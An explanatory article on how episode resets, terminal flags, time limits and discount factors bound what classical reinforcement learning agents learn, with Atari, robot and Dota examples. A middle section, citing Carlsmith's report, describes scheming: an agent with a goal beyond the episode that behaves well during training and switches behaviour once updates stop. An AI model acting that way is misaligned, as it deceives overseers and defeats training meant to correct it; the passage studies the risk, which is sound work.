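# Episode resets, time limits and the lack of memory between episodes in classical reinforcement learning agents

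## How reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right move. The program tries something and receives a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to make moves followed by better scores more likely. In the 2010s, researchers used this method to build programs that played Atari video games, chess and Go, and programs that controlled robots, many of them simulated.

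Researchers trained nearly all classical reinforcement learning agents in short runs called episodes, such as one game or one attempt by a robot to walk. When an episode ended, the training software reset the game or robot to a starting state that did not depend on how the episode had gone. If the agent had a working memory, the software normally cleared that too. This arrangement was mostly a practical convenience, but it also determined which consequences of an action could affect what the agent learned. That matters for whether an agent trained this way could come to pursue anything beyond its current episode.

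### A game on five squares

A game small enough to work out by hand makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Five squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a counter starts on square 3. On each turn the player moves the counter one square left or right. If the counter moves right from square 5, the player gets a gold coin. If it moves left from square 1, the player gets nothing. Either move ends the game, and the next game starts with the counter back on square 3.

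The agent is the program that picks the moves. The environment is everything else, meaning the squares and the rules for awarding the coin and ending the game. On each turn, called a step, the agent receives an observation, here the number of the square, and outputs an action, left or right. An observation can leave out information. A robot's front camera does not show what is behind the robot, and the number of the square does not show how many turns have passed. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives each action a probability for each observation. Before training, the policy might give left and right equal probability.

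After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 when the counter goes off the right-hand end and 0 at every other step. Chess has the same structure, and McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) gives it as a standard example. The state is the board position, an action is a legal move, and the reward, which arrives only when the game is over, is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

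What the agent learns to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action. Usually designers shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, for every further step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight from square 3 off the right-hand end collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the start is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

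A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return to expect from a given state, which depends on the policy. If the agent moves left or right with equal probability and rewards are not discounted, the value of a square is the probability of leaving on the right from there. This probability rises in steps of 1/6, from 1/6 for square 1 to 5/6 for square 5. If the agent always moves right, every square is worth one coin.

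The agent has to learn these values from play, and there are two basic ways to do it. Monte Carlo methods wait until the game is over and use the return that actually came. The other way, bootstrapping, updates after a single step and uses the agent's own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. The one-step training target is

target = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and V is the current value function. The algorithm then moves the estimate for the square it has just left some fraction of the way towards the target.

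Suppose all estimates start at 0, the fraction is one half, γ is 0.9, and the agent happens to move right three times in every game.

| Estimates after | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Game 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Game 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Very many games | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In game 1 only the last move changes an estimate, because only that move earns a coin. No square follows it, so its target is the reward alone. In game 2 the move from square 4 to square 5 still earns nothing, but square 5 now has an estimate of 0.5, so the target for square 4 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its estimate moves halfway to that target. The coin's effect on the estimates spreads back one square per game until it reaches the start of the game, where it stops in this version of the algorithm.

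Many of the game agents estimated the value of each action in each state and chose the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this kind, uses the value of the best action in the next state as the bootstrapped part of the target. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising those of actions that led to good returns. Atari screens and chess positions are too numerous to list in a table, so a neural network replaces the table, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

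### Acting and training

Acting and training are separate processes, and a lot of confusion about what such agents "want" comes from mixing up the two. While the agent acts, its weights are fixed. It receives an observation and chooses an action at each step, and the game ends after a few steps (at least three on the five squares). Training uses the record of what happened to change the weights a little, and repeats this over thousands or millions of episodes. Some algorithms update after every move, as in the table, which makes the separation less clear in practice, but each update is small, and a skilled policy takes a great many games to learn.

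A reset clears the counter's position, and the software clears the agent's working memory if it has one, while the weights carry over to the next episode. An agent plays better in its ten-thousandth game than in its first, but has no record of the games in between.

It also follows that "the agent maximises return" describes training, in which the algorithm adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the return. What the trained network computes while it acts is a separate question. An agent with the table above, for example, looks up a few numbers and compares them.

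### Where an episode ends

Tasks that break up naturally into runs, like games, are episodic. Continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a chemical plant or running a robot over its whole working life, have no such breaks, and every later reward counts.

The five-square game is nearly episodic, but a policy that goes right from square 3 and left from square 4 moves between them forever. Designers usually end such loops with a step limit, such as 20 moves, which creates a different kind of ending. If the counter goes off the end of the row, that is a termination, an ending that belongs to the task and after which no coin can follow. If the limit stops the game with the counter on square 4, that is a truncation, an ending imposed from outside on a game that could have continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that how to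 treat the limit depends on the designers' goal. The limit is part of the task if they want the best performance within a fixed period, but if they want good performance indefinitely, it serves only to give the agent more varied experience.

Episodes can be defined as parts of one continuing process. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025), a paper on updating policies without degrading performance, defines an episodic process as one with a reset state. The agent receives no reward in this state, eventually reaches it under any policy, and moves from it directly to the initial state. The shuttling policy breaks the requirement that the agent eventually reach the reset state, and a step limit restores it. An episode is the stretch up to the first visit to the reset state. Because the process always starts again, it visits the reset state infinitely often. Under this definition, the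 five-square game is a single endless sequence: 3, 4, 5, reset, 3, 2, 1, reset, and so on.

Nothing in the stream of experience prevents an algorithm from crediting a move in one game with a coin in the next. Delgrange and colleagues note that algorithms often stop adding up rewards when an episode ends, using a flag in the code that marks the episode as done. This is a choice about the learning rule, and a designer could leave the flag out without changing the game.

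### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report written at Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that people call an episode from the unit that the learning rule works with. He calls the first the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming stretch of time that designers have decided to call an episode, often because they give a reward at the end of it. His examples are a game of chess and a chatbot's conversation with one user.

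The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action in which its consequences can affect the training updates. Training does not correct an agent for ignoring consequences beyond that span. Carlsmith points out that if training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but no longer, because no update could respond to a consequence more distant than that.

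Carlsmith means a causal response in which the agent acts, the consequence happens, and then an update follows that depends on that consequence. His definition excludes cases where a human supervisor predicts that an action will lead to many coins next month and rewards it today, though he points out that this is one way to train for distant results using short episodes.

What people call an episode often matches the period over which training pushes the agent to improve its results. The environment resets between games, or there is no obvious way for a move in one game to affect the score in another, and people choose their unit with that in mind. But the match needs checking. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and someone might call the prediction of a single token an episode. Carlsmith's understanding is that this would mislead, because the usual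 training setup also favours computation that helps predict later tokens.

Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, where no update depends on anything that happens later. The incentivized episode is then ten minutes long, but the system could learn either to get as many coins as possible in that window or to get as many as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour inside the window, they earn the same reward. Training might produce the second goal for another reason, for instance if it is simpler to represent and the training process favours simple solutions. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which has run for far less than a trillion years and so cannot have selected for concern about the next trillion, yet some people do care about it.

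The definition of an episode is harder to apply when pursuing a long-term goal earns more reward within the episode than pursuing a short-term one. For example, a supervisor might reward a system today for decisions that look good for a company's profits over many years, and judge them well enough that the best-scoring policy is to actually aim at those profits. Carlsmith grants that it is natural to say training pushes towards the long-term goal in this case. He still classes the goal as reaching beyond the episode, because the future profits themselves never affect a training update, but he admits that a precise definition would be tricky.

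One reader who commented on the version Carlsmith posted online went further and thought the concept of the incentivized episode was confused enough to invalidate some of his conclusions about how probable such goals are. The commenter allowed that the problem might be minor if it only changed "cannot happen, by definition" to "rare". The concept seems adequate for agents that play Atari or balance a pole, since one can read the learning rule and see which rewards enter each update. One cannot use it to work out what goal the trained agent ends up with, and Carlsmith does not try to.

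### Goals that reach past the episode

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode ends, such as "coins over all time". Carlsmith uses "goal" in a fairly demanding sense, for systems that one can understand well as making and carrying out plans towards some objective, using a model of the world. The table of values for the five squares does not have goals in this sense.

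Scheming is performing well in training as a means to a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith reserves the word for agents that do this to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. He says such an agent must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, have a beyond-episode goal, and judge that scoring well now will serve that goal by leading to power.

The five-square game shows why an agent has a reason to hide its goal during training only if that goal extends beyond the current game. Suppose a far more sophisticated agent wants to send the counter off the left-hand end in as many games as possible, for as long as the game exists. If it goes left now, it gets no coin, and the update makes it less likely to go left in future. So it might go right throughout training, collecting coins, and start going left once its weights are no longer being updated. If its goal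 covered only the current game, it would gain nothing by waiting, so it would go left at once and training would correct it. An agent that wants the coin in the current game goes right, with no hidden plan for later games. It could still deceive people if that earned it the coin, which Carlsmith also counts as a danger, but the deception would serve the current episode.

He was worried about much more capable systems than game players. His gut estimate was about a 25 per cent chance of scheming in a somewhat better than human-level model that is goal-directed, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. He also thought that training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. It is debatable whether the older agents could have formed goals that extend beyond the episode at all, but their training tasks were very short, with games lasting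 minutes, robot trials lasting seconds, and a reset after each.

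## What a reset does to the environment and to the learning target

A reset at the end of an episode usually does two things together. It returns the environment to a starting state, and it makes the learning algorithm stop counting rewards at that point. Either can happen without the other. In Atari training, for example, the algorithm often treated an episode as over while the game continued.

### The Atari emulator

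Researchers mostly ran Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console and lets an agent press its buttons. According to the emulator's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the emulator stops when a game ends and does not resume until the training program sends a "system reset" command, which is separate from the console's reset switch. An agent therefore cannot restart a game by pressing buttons, and a game that would normally restart by itself after a while does not.

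The system reset loads the emulator's initial configuration. In almost all games this is the same state every time, and the same sequence of button presses always leads to the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed how well an agent could score by exploiting this. Their program, the Brute, keeps a tree of every sequence of play it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, while the deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's 2015 neural-network agent, averaged 3,501.

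Researchers tried several ways of making memorised sequences useless. One was to start each game with a random number of idle actions, so that the agent takes over at a slightly different moment. A wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the emulator, usually handles this. The wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, idles for 1 to 30 steps, then presses the fire button in games that wait for the player to begin (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*). Machado and colleagues found that idling helped little. It has no effect in Freeway, and in the other games everything after the starting state remains deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well. Another way was to start from positions in a human's game. This has the same weakness and also makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that starts late in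 a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommended "sticky actions", where at each frame the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the agent's choice. The emulator's developers picked the highest probability at which human testers noticed no lag. With sticky actions, the average score of the Brute, an algorithm that memorises action sequences, fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix, while DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN's barely changed. The Farama Foundation lists a repeat probability of 0.25 for versions 0 and 5 of the game environments and zero for version 4.

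Sticky actions make the course of a game unpredictable, but they don't change its starting state. A reset can return the agent to the same state every time or to a random one, and this choice doesn't affect the link between one episode and the next.

### Board games and robots

A chess program resets by writing a few dozen values into memory. It has to put the 32 pieces on their starting squares, give White the move and restore castling rights. It also has to clear the record of earlier positions, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs three times. Each game then starts from the same state, however the previous one went.

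To reset a simulated robot, the simulator overwrites its joint angles and speeds with starting values, often adding a little random noise. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to steer between obstacles, and each full reset drew a new starting position and goal. A reset can also change the shapes, positions and textures of objects, according to *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* in the documentation for the robot simulator ManiSkill.

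Resetting a physical robot's environment requires moving real objects, whereas a simulator can overwrite its stored state. If the robot has pushed a block off the table, the simplest solution is for a person to put it back and start the next attempt. Where the arm can reach everything, a script can do the reset, for example by sweeping the blocks to the middle of a tray and returning the arm to a fixed pose. Engineers can also build the reset into the equipment, for example with a bin that tips the objects dropped into it back to the pickup area.

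None of these methods restores the scene exactly. The person puts the block down a centimetre to the left, the gripper wears, and the objects from the bin land in a different heap. This variation is harmless as long as it does not depend on how the last attempt went. Sometimes it does, as when the robot has wedged a block into a corner that the sweeping script cannot reach.

### Why an action cannot change what the next episode offers

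Let H stand for everything that happened in one episode, including its final state, and let S₀ be the first state of the next. The reset makes the two independent:

P(S₀ = s | H) = μ(s) for every state s and every H

Here μ is a fixed distribution of starting states. In an Atari game without idle actions, μ puts all its probability on one state. For Wang and colleagues' robot, μ covers many combinations of position and goal.

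If the agent follows a policy π in the next episode, the return it can expect there is

J(π) = Σ μ(s) V(s)

where the sum runs over the starting states and V is the value function of π. Nothing the agent did in the previous episode appears on the right-hand side. If two actions in game 10 are compared by the points they lead to in games 10 and 11 together, game 11 adds the same amount to both. An agent that cared about game 11 would still have no reason to choose one move over another in game 10 because of the position it left on the board.

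This independence is exact only for an agent whose weights stay fixed, because J depends on the policy and training on game 10 changes the policy. An action can therefore affect how well the agent plays later by changing what it learns, even though it cannot change the later game itself.

An action cannot change the next starting state, but it can make the next game start sooner, and on the five squares that is enough to change the best move. Suppose the counter is on square 1 and the reset itself takes no step. The coin in the current game is five moves away. If the counter drops off the left-hand end instead, the next coin is only four moves away, one to leave the row and three in the new game. If the goal is to collect coins as soon as possible, including those from later games, the agent should move left. The way the learning algorithm treats the last step prevents a trained agent from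 learning to do this.

### The zero after the last reward

Call the flag that marks an episode as done d, with the value 1 at a termination and 0 at every other step. With the flag, the one-step target becomes

target = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

When an episode terminates, the second term of the target is zero and only the reward remains, as on the last move of the five-square game. This is equivalent to giving the terminal state a value of zero. A Monte Carlo return also stops at termination, so it includes no rewards from the next game.

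The terminal flag matters especially in DQN, because DQN does not train on a game's steps in order. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes how it stores each step as a separate record of the state, action, next state, reward and flag, then trains on records picked at random from a large memory. No update uses a whole game, so whether value flows back across an episode boundary depends on the flag in one record.

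In the five-square example, with γ = 0.9 and the flag in place, dropping off the left-hand end from square 1 is worth 0 and moving right is worth 0.66, so the agent moves right. Without the flag, the algorithm bootstraps from square 3 of the next game, and the estimates settle at 2.69 for dropping off and 2.42 for moving right. The agent therefore drops off, giving up the coin in the current game to reach the next one sooner, even though the reset is as thorough as before.

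Zero is a low value only if the agent could otherwise have expected a positive return. Roderick and colleagues note that almost all the Atari games give positive rewards, so the agent misses out on points when an episode ends early and learns to avoid this. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finishes, zero is the best value available, and an agent may learn to end the episode by crashing. Designers therefore often add a penalty for bad endings. Wang and colleagues give their robot −10 for hitting an obstacle and +10 for reaching its goal.

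### Lost lives as endings

Many Atari games give the player several lives and end when the last is lost. During training, the 2015 version of DQN set the terminal flag each time the agent lost a life, but DeepMind evaluated the agent on full games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that Rainbow and IQN, two later agents built on DQN, did the same.

The wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 reports a termination when the agent loses a life but has others left. The training program then calls for a reset, as it does after any termination, but the wrapper passes the call on to the emulator only if the game is over. Otherwise it takes one idle step, and play continues with the enemies and score as they were. According to the code comments, DeepMind used this practice because it helps value estimation.

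Roderick and colleagues trained DQN with and without treating each lost life as the end of an episode. In Breakout, the agent with these extra endings improved much faster. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, a more complicated game with longer episodes, the agent with the extra endings stayed well ahead throughout. The researchers thought it reasonable to give the agent this information, since most people already know that losing a life is bad when they first play an Atari game.

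They also saw that it breaks the independence described above. If the agent clears many bricks before dropping the ball, its next life starts with many fewer bricks in the wall. The distribution of starting states now depends on the policy and on what the agent did in the previous life.

A small example shows how this affects the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is about to lose a life whatever it does. Action A earns 10 points and ends the life. Action B earns 8 points and also ends the life, but leaves the agent in a position from which the next life earns 20 points more than it would after A. Let x be the points the next life earns after A, ignoring discounting.

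| Where the algorithm puts the boundary | Target for A | Target for B | Action the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the lost life | 10 | 8 | A |
| At the end of the game | 10 + x | 28 + x | B |

When each life is a separate episode, the agent learns to take A and scores 18 points less over the whole game, the score its designers judge it by. It plays many lives from the position that B leaves, so its value function learns to rate that position 20 points higher than the one A leaves. But the learning target for B does not include the value of the next position, so no update carries the higher value back to the choice between A and B.

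In Carlsmith's terms, the game is the intuitive episode here and the life is the incentivized one. Training does not respond to B's advantage, even though it comes only a short time later in the same game. If episodes end with the game instead of the life, the agent can learn to prefer B, though discounting limits this. With γ = 0.99, B stays ahead if the extra 20 points arrive all at once within 229 steps.

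Roderick and colleagues found it hard to imagine a game in which the best policy would be to lose a life. But *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a research framework, reports that ending an episode at each lost life improves performance in some of the simpler games, and cites an earlier finding that it hurts performance in others because the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. Setting the future value to zero overstates those consequences when the player has lives left. An agent with three more lives, each worth about 50 points, still has about 150 points to come, but its target when it loses a life is the same as if it had none left.

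Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, not whenever the agent loses a life. They doubted that the extra endings were useful and wanted agents to learn with as little game-specific information as possible, but they acknowledged that an agent trained this way often has trouble learning that losing a life matters. Stable-Baselines3 turns the extra endings on by default, whereas *Dopamine*, EnvPool and the wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* leave them off. The choice affects results enough that *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), after comparing agents with and without the extra endings on a small set of games, concludes that scores from the two groups are not comparable.

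### Separating the flag from the reset

Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to robot navigation, where a collision usually ends the episode and the robot moves to a new scene at once. They argued that this deprives the robot of practice in the places where it most needs it, especially early in training, when it collides often. In their version, a collision still sets the termination flag, so the target is the −10 penalty alone, but the robot stays where it is and tries again. The simulator draws a new scene only after a set number of collisions.

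They also left the step just after a collision out of the memory, unless it was another collision. Training on that step in the ordinary way would have given the position in contact with the obstacle value from whatever the robot achieved afterwards, which would be misleading because any collision ends the attempt in testing. With a limit of two collisions, the robot reached its goal in 96 per cent of tests in the training environment, against 93 per cent with the usual practice. In an environment it had not seen before, it succeeded in 80 per cent of tests, against 74 per cent. Each figure is an average over ten training runs of 50,000 steps. The gain is modest, but it came from changing when the scene was reset while the learning algorithm still treated a collision as an ending.

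A reset can also move the agent without changing the learning target. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) sent agents back to the start at random moments during training and made no update for the jump. The agents kept their learned values, which did not treat the place where the jump happened as an ending. On a large grid, moderate rates of resetting helped the agent find the shortest path in fewer training steps. This was partly because resets interrupted long detours, so the agent reached the goal more often. The remaining paths were also more direct, so knowledge of the reward spread back towards the start in fewer episodes.

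A later experiment used a grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the edge. Resetting sped up learning there too, without changing the route the agent learned. The discount factor γ did affect the best route, with a lower γ favouring a longer path well away from the cliff and a higher γ favouring a shorter, riskier one. At very high reset rates the benefit of resetting shrank or disappeared, because the agent rarely reached the goal. The finding that resetting leaves the solution unchanged comes from these small grids, where a table holds all the values.

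The two operations therefore combine in every possible way:

| Event | Environment returns to a start? | Target stops at the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | Yes | Yes |
| Lost life in the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper | No | Yes |
| Early collision in the method of Wang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Random reset in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No, the algorithm skips the jump |
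| Ordinary move | No | No |

A step limit also ends an episode and triggers a reset, but it is less clear whether the learning target should stop there, because the task could have continued.

### What gets through a reset

Treating episodes as independent assumes that the reset restores everything, but a program can easily miss something. A common example is the random-number generator, which produces a fixed sequence that looks random and stores its place in that sequence as a hidden number.

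The original Atari consoles had this kind of leak, and game programmers relied on it. Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that each game had to start its random number sequence from a value built into the cartridge. To vary the games, programmers advanced the sequence once per frame, even on the title and end screens. People take an unpredictable time to press the button, so each new game began at a different place in the sequence. If a player restarted from the end screen, that place could depend partly on how long the last game had lasted. The emulator's system reset returns the sequence to its starting value along with everything else, which is one reason memorised action sequences worked so well there.

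Sticky actions brought random numbers back, and the source of those numbers matters. If the emulator and the agent drew them from one shared generator, every random move by the agent would shift the sequence of later action repeats, including those in later games. According to the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017), the emulator's developers ruled this out in version 0.5.0, which introduced the repeats and stopped using the programming language's shared generator. Plangym, a library for planning with saved game states, lets the user choose whether restoring a state also restores the random seed. If it does not, the same actions from the same saved position can lead to different results.

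Stable-Baselines3 still has a small connection of this sort when its own sticky actions are on. Its wrapper uses the environment's random number generator both to decide whether to repeat an action and to choose the number of idle steps at the start of the next game. A game that lasts one step longer uses one more random number, so the next game may begin after 12 idle steps instead of 25. Strictly speaking, the agent's actions have affected a later starting state. But the agent cannot see the generator or predict its output, so it cannot tell which actions lead to a better start. Each possible number of idle steps remains equally likely, and the agent's expected return from the next game is unchanged.

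A leak in a physical robot's scene can be easier to exploit, because the robot can see it. Suppose a robot is learning to grasp blocks from a tray, and a push that wedges a block into the corner makes the current grasp slightly easier. If the sweeping script cannot free the block, each such push makes the next attempt harder. The robot's camera would show the wedged block, so an algorithm that counted rewards across attempts could learn to avoid the push. An algorithm that counts only the rewards within each attempt credits the push with the easier grasp but ignores the difficulty it causes in later attempts.

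## How far ahead the discount factor lets an agent look

Rewards received after a reset don't count toward the return of the episode before it. In many Atari agents, the discount factor γ reduced the weight of future rewards to almost nothing at delays much shorter than a full game.

### From a number to seconds

A reward that arrives k steps after an action has weight γᵏ in the return for that action. The sum of all these weights measures how much of the future the agent takes into account:

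S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − γ)

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. An agent that earns 1 point at every step forever then has a discounted return of 100, the same as if it earned 1 point for 100 steps with no discounting. The weights fall smoothly, however, and a reward 100 steps away still has 37 per cent of its full value.

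The half-life is the number of steps after which a reward's weight has fallen to one half. Solving γʰ = 0.5 gives

h = ln 0.5 / ln γ

which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69 of the effective horizon. At the other extreme, γ = 0 gives a horizon of a single step, which some experiments on later episodes use so that only the immediate reward counts.

The Atari console runs at 60 frames a second, and agents usually choose an action every fourth frame, so they make 15 decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is therefore 6.7 seconds and the half-life 4.6 seconds. An agent trained this way on the raw game score should prefer 1 point now to 1,000 points 46 seconds from now. Researchers often capped games at five minutes, or 4,500 decisions. At the first decision, a reward at the cap is multiplied by about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

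Rounding turns this gradual decline into something closer to a cutoff. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If an action leads to about 1 point in the next few seconds, a further point that arrives more than 110 seconds later is too small, once discounted, to change the stored number. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode still runs to the end of the game in theory, but in practice it can end about two minutes after each action.

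### Whether the discount or the reset comes first

Some later agents looked much further ahead. DeepMind's Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes training it with 32 settings at once, each pairing a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 with a different weight on an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. At γ = 0.9999 the horizon is 10,000 decisions, or 11 minutes. The games were capped at 30 minutes, and at the first decision, a reward arriving at the cap still had 7 per cent of its full value.

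The game Skiing shows why a long horizon can matter. The player skis downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the total time. The only reward is a penalty at the end, proportional to that total. Suppose a run takes a minute, or 900 decisions. As the agent approaches the first gate, the five seconds for missing it are discounted to 0.0006 seconds with γ = 0.99, but only to 4.6 seconds with γ = 0.9999.

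A low γ also rewards skiing slowly in this game, because delaying the final penalty shrinks its discounted value. For a run of T decisions, the discounted penalty is proportional to T × γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, this starts to fall once T passes about 100, so the best policy is to ski as slowly as possible. With γ = 0.9999, it starts to fall only after about 10,000 decisions, and a one-minute run is better than one that lasts until the cap. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, scored −29,968 on Skiing, while random play scored −17,098 and the human benchmark was −4,337. Deliberately slow skiing may be part of the explanation, but the score alone is not enough to confirm it.

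Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also raised γ to 0.9999 in R2D2, the agent they had built on. They report that it then beat the human benchmark on Skiing, though the average in their results, −4,596, is slightly below that benchmark. When they used the same γ for every game, training became very unstable and final performance suffered. Agent57 avoided this by choosing a setting at the start of each episode, based on which settings had recently produced the best scores. It soon settled on a high γ for Skiing, while in Gravitar and Crazy Climber it started with low values and raised them as it improved.

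OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in 2019, had much longer episodes. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent makes a decision every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 per game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the team took a skilled agent trained with γ = 0.9993, a horizon of three minutes, and continued training it with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains diminished. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the agent's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, which makes the horizon 14 minutes.

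Berner and colleagues concluded that the agent could learn to maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. But the agent also received rewards along the way, for example for collecting resources, and a higher γ gives more weight to winning relative to these. An agent could win more often because of that shift without planning any further ahead, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

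The machines playing the games also sent their results to the learning algorithm in pieces of 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, far short of 14 minutes. Anything that happened later could affect an update only through the value function's estimate at the end of the piece, just as the coin's value spread back one square at a time on the five squares.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used no discount. It trained its value function to predict the result of the game, which had the same weight at the first move as at the last, so only the reset at the end of the game limited how far ahead it looked. A discount would have mattered less in board games because they are short. Berner and colleagues put a typical chess game at 80 moves, over which γ = 0.99 would still leave the result 45 per cent of its weight.

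| Agent | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Episode | Weight of a final reward at the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent with a common setting | 0.99 | 6.7 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 5-minute cap | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Agent57, lowest γ | 0.99 | 6.7 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 30-minute cap | 10⁻¹¹⁸ |
| Agent57, highest γ | 0.9999 | 11 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 30-minute cap | 0.07 |
| OpenAI Five, before the horizon experiment | 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | about 45 minutes | under 10⁻⁶ |
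| OpenAI Five, highest γ | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | about 45 minutes | 0.04 |
| AlphaZero | none | whole game | none | about 80 moves in chess | 1 |

For simulated robots, the horizon in seconds depends on how often the robot acts. At 20 decisions a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 5 seconds and γ = 0.999 gives 50 seconds. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that the larger value often made performance worse in continuing tasks.

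### Why designers did not simply raise γ

One reason is noise. A return with a long horizon adds up more rewards, and each brings its own randomness. If the random part of each reward has variance σ² and is independent of the others, the variance of the discounted return is

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²)

This variance is about 50σ² for γ = 0.99 and 5,000σ² for γ = 0.9999. An action that earns one extra point immediately still raises the return by one point, but the return varies so much more at the higher γ that the algorithm needs about 100 times as much data to detect the difference with the same confidence. Real rewards are not independent, so the exact ratio will differ. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave high-variance returns as the reason Agent57 needed so much data on Skiing. It passed the human benchmark there only after 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play at normal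 speed, whereas it had passed it on 51 games within the first 5 billion.

Bootstrapping reduces the noise by replacing most of the later rewards with an estimate, but a high γ makes the estimates harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states. The agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, and earns 3 points on each move from A to B, an average of 1 point per step.

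| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 2.02 |

An agent choosing between A and B needs only the difference between their values, which stays close to 2, while the values grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. At γ = 0.99, errors of about 1 per cent in opposite directions are enough to hide the difference, and at γ = 0.9999 errors of 0.01 per cent would be enough. For every state, a neural network has to learn the large part the two values share before its estimates are accurate enough to show the small difference.

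Errors also build up through bootstrapping. Suppose every target is too high by a small amount ε. Each estimate then takes on ε plus γ times the error in the next estimate, so the errors settle at e = ε + γe, which gives

e = ε/(1 − γ)

If every update target is too high by ε, value estimates in a continuing task can become too high by ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 10,000ε at γ = 0.9999. Q-learning is prone to errors of this kind because it uses the highest of several estimates, which tends to be one that is too high. Termination limits the build-up because the target at that step contains no estimate. Short episodes can therefore hide problems that a high γ would cause in a continuing task.

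### Subtracting the average reward

Naik and colleagues removed the large common part of the values with a method called reward centering. The algorithm keeps an estimate r̄ of the average reward per step and subtracts it from every reward:

target = r − r̄ + γV(s′)

This works because a discounted value in a continuing task breaks down into

V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + a small error

where r(π) is the long-run average reward of the policy π, and ṽ(s) is how much more or less than the average the agent will collect in total after starting from s. The error disappears as γ approaches 1. The first part is the same for every state, so it has no effect on which action is best. In the three-state loop, subtracting it at γ = 0.99 leaves values of 1.01 for A and −1.01 for B.

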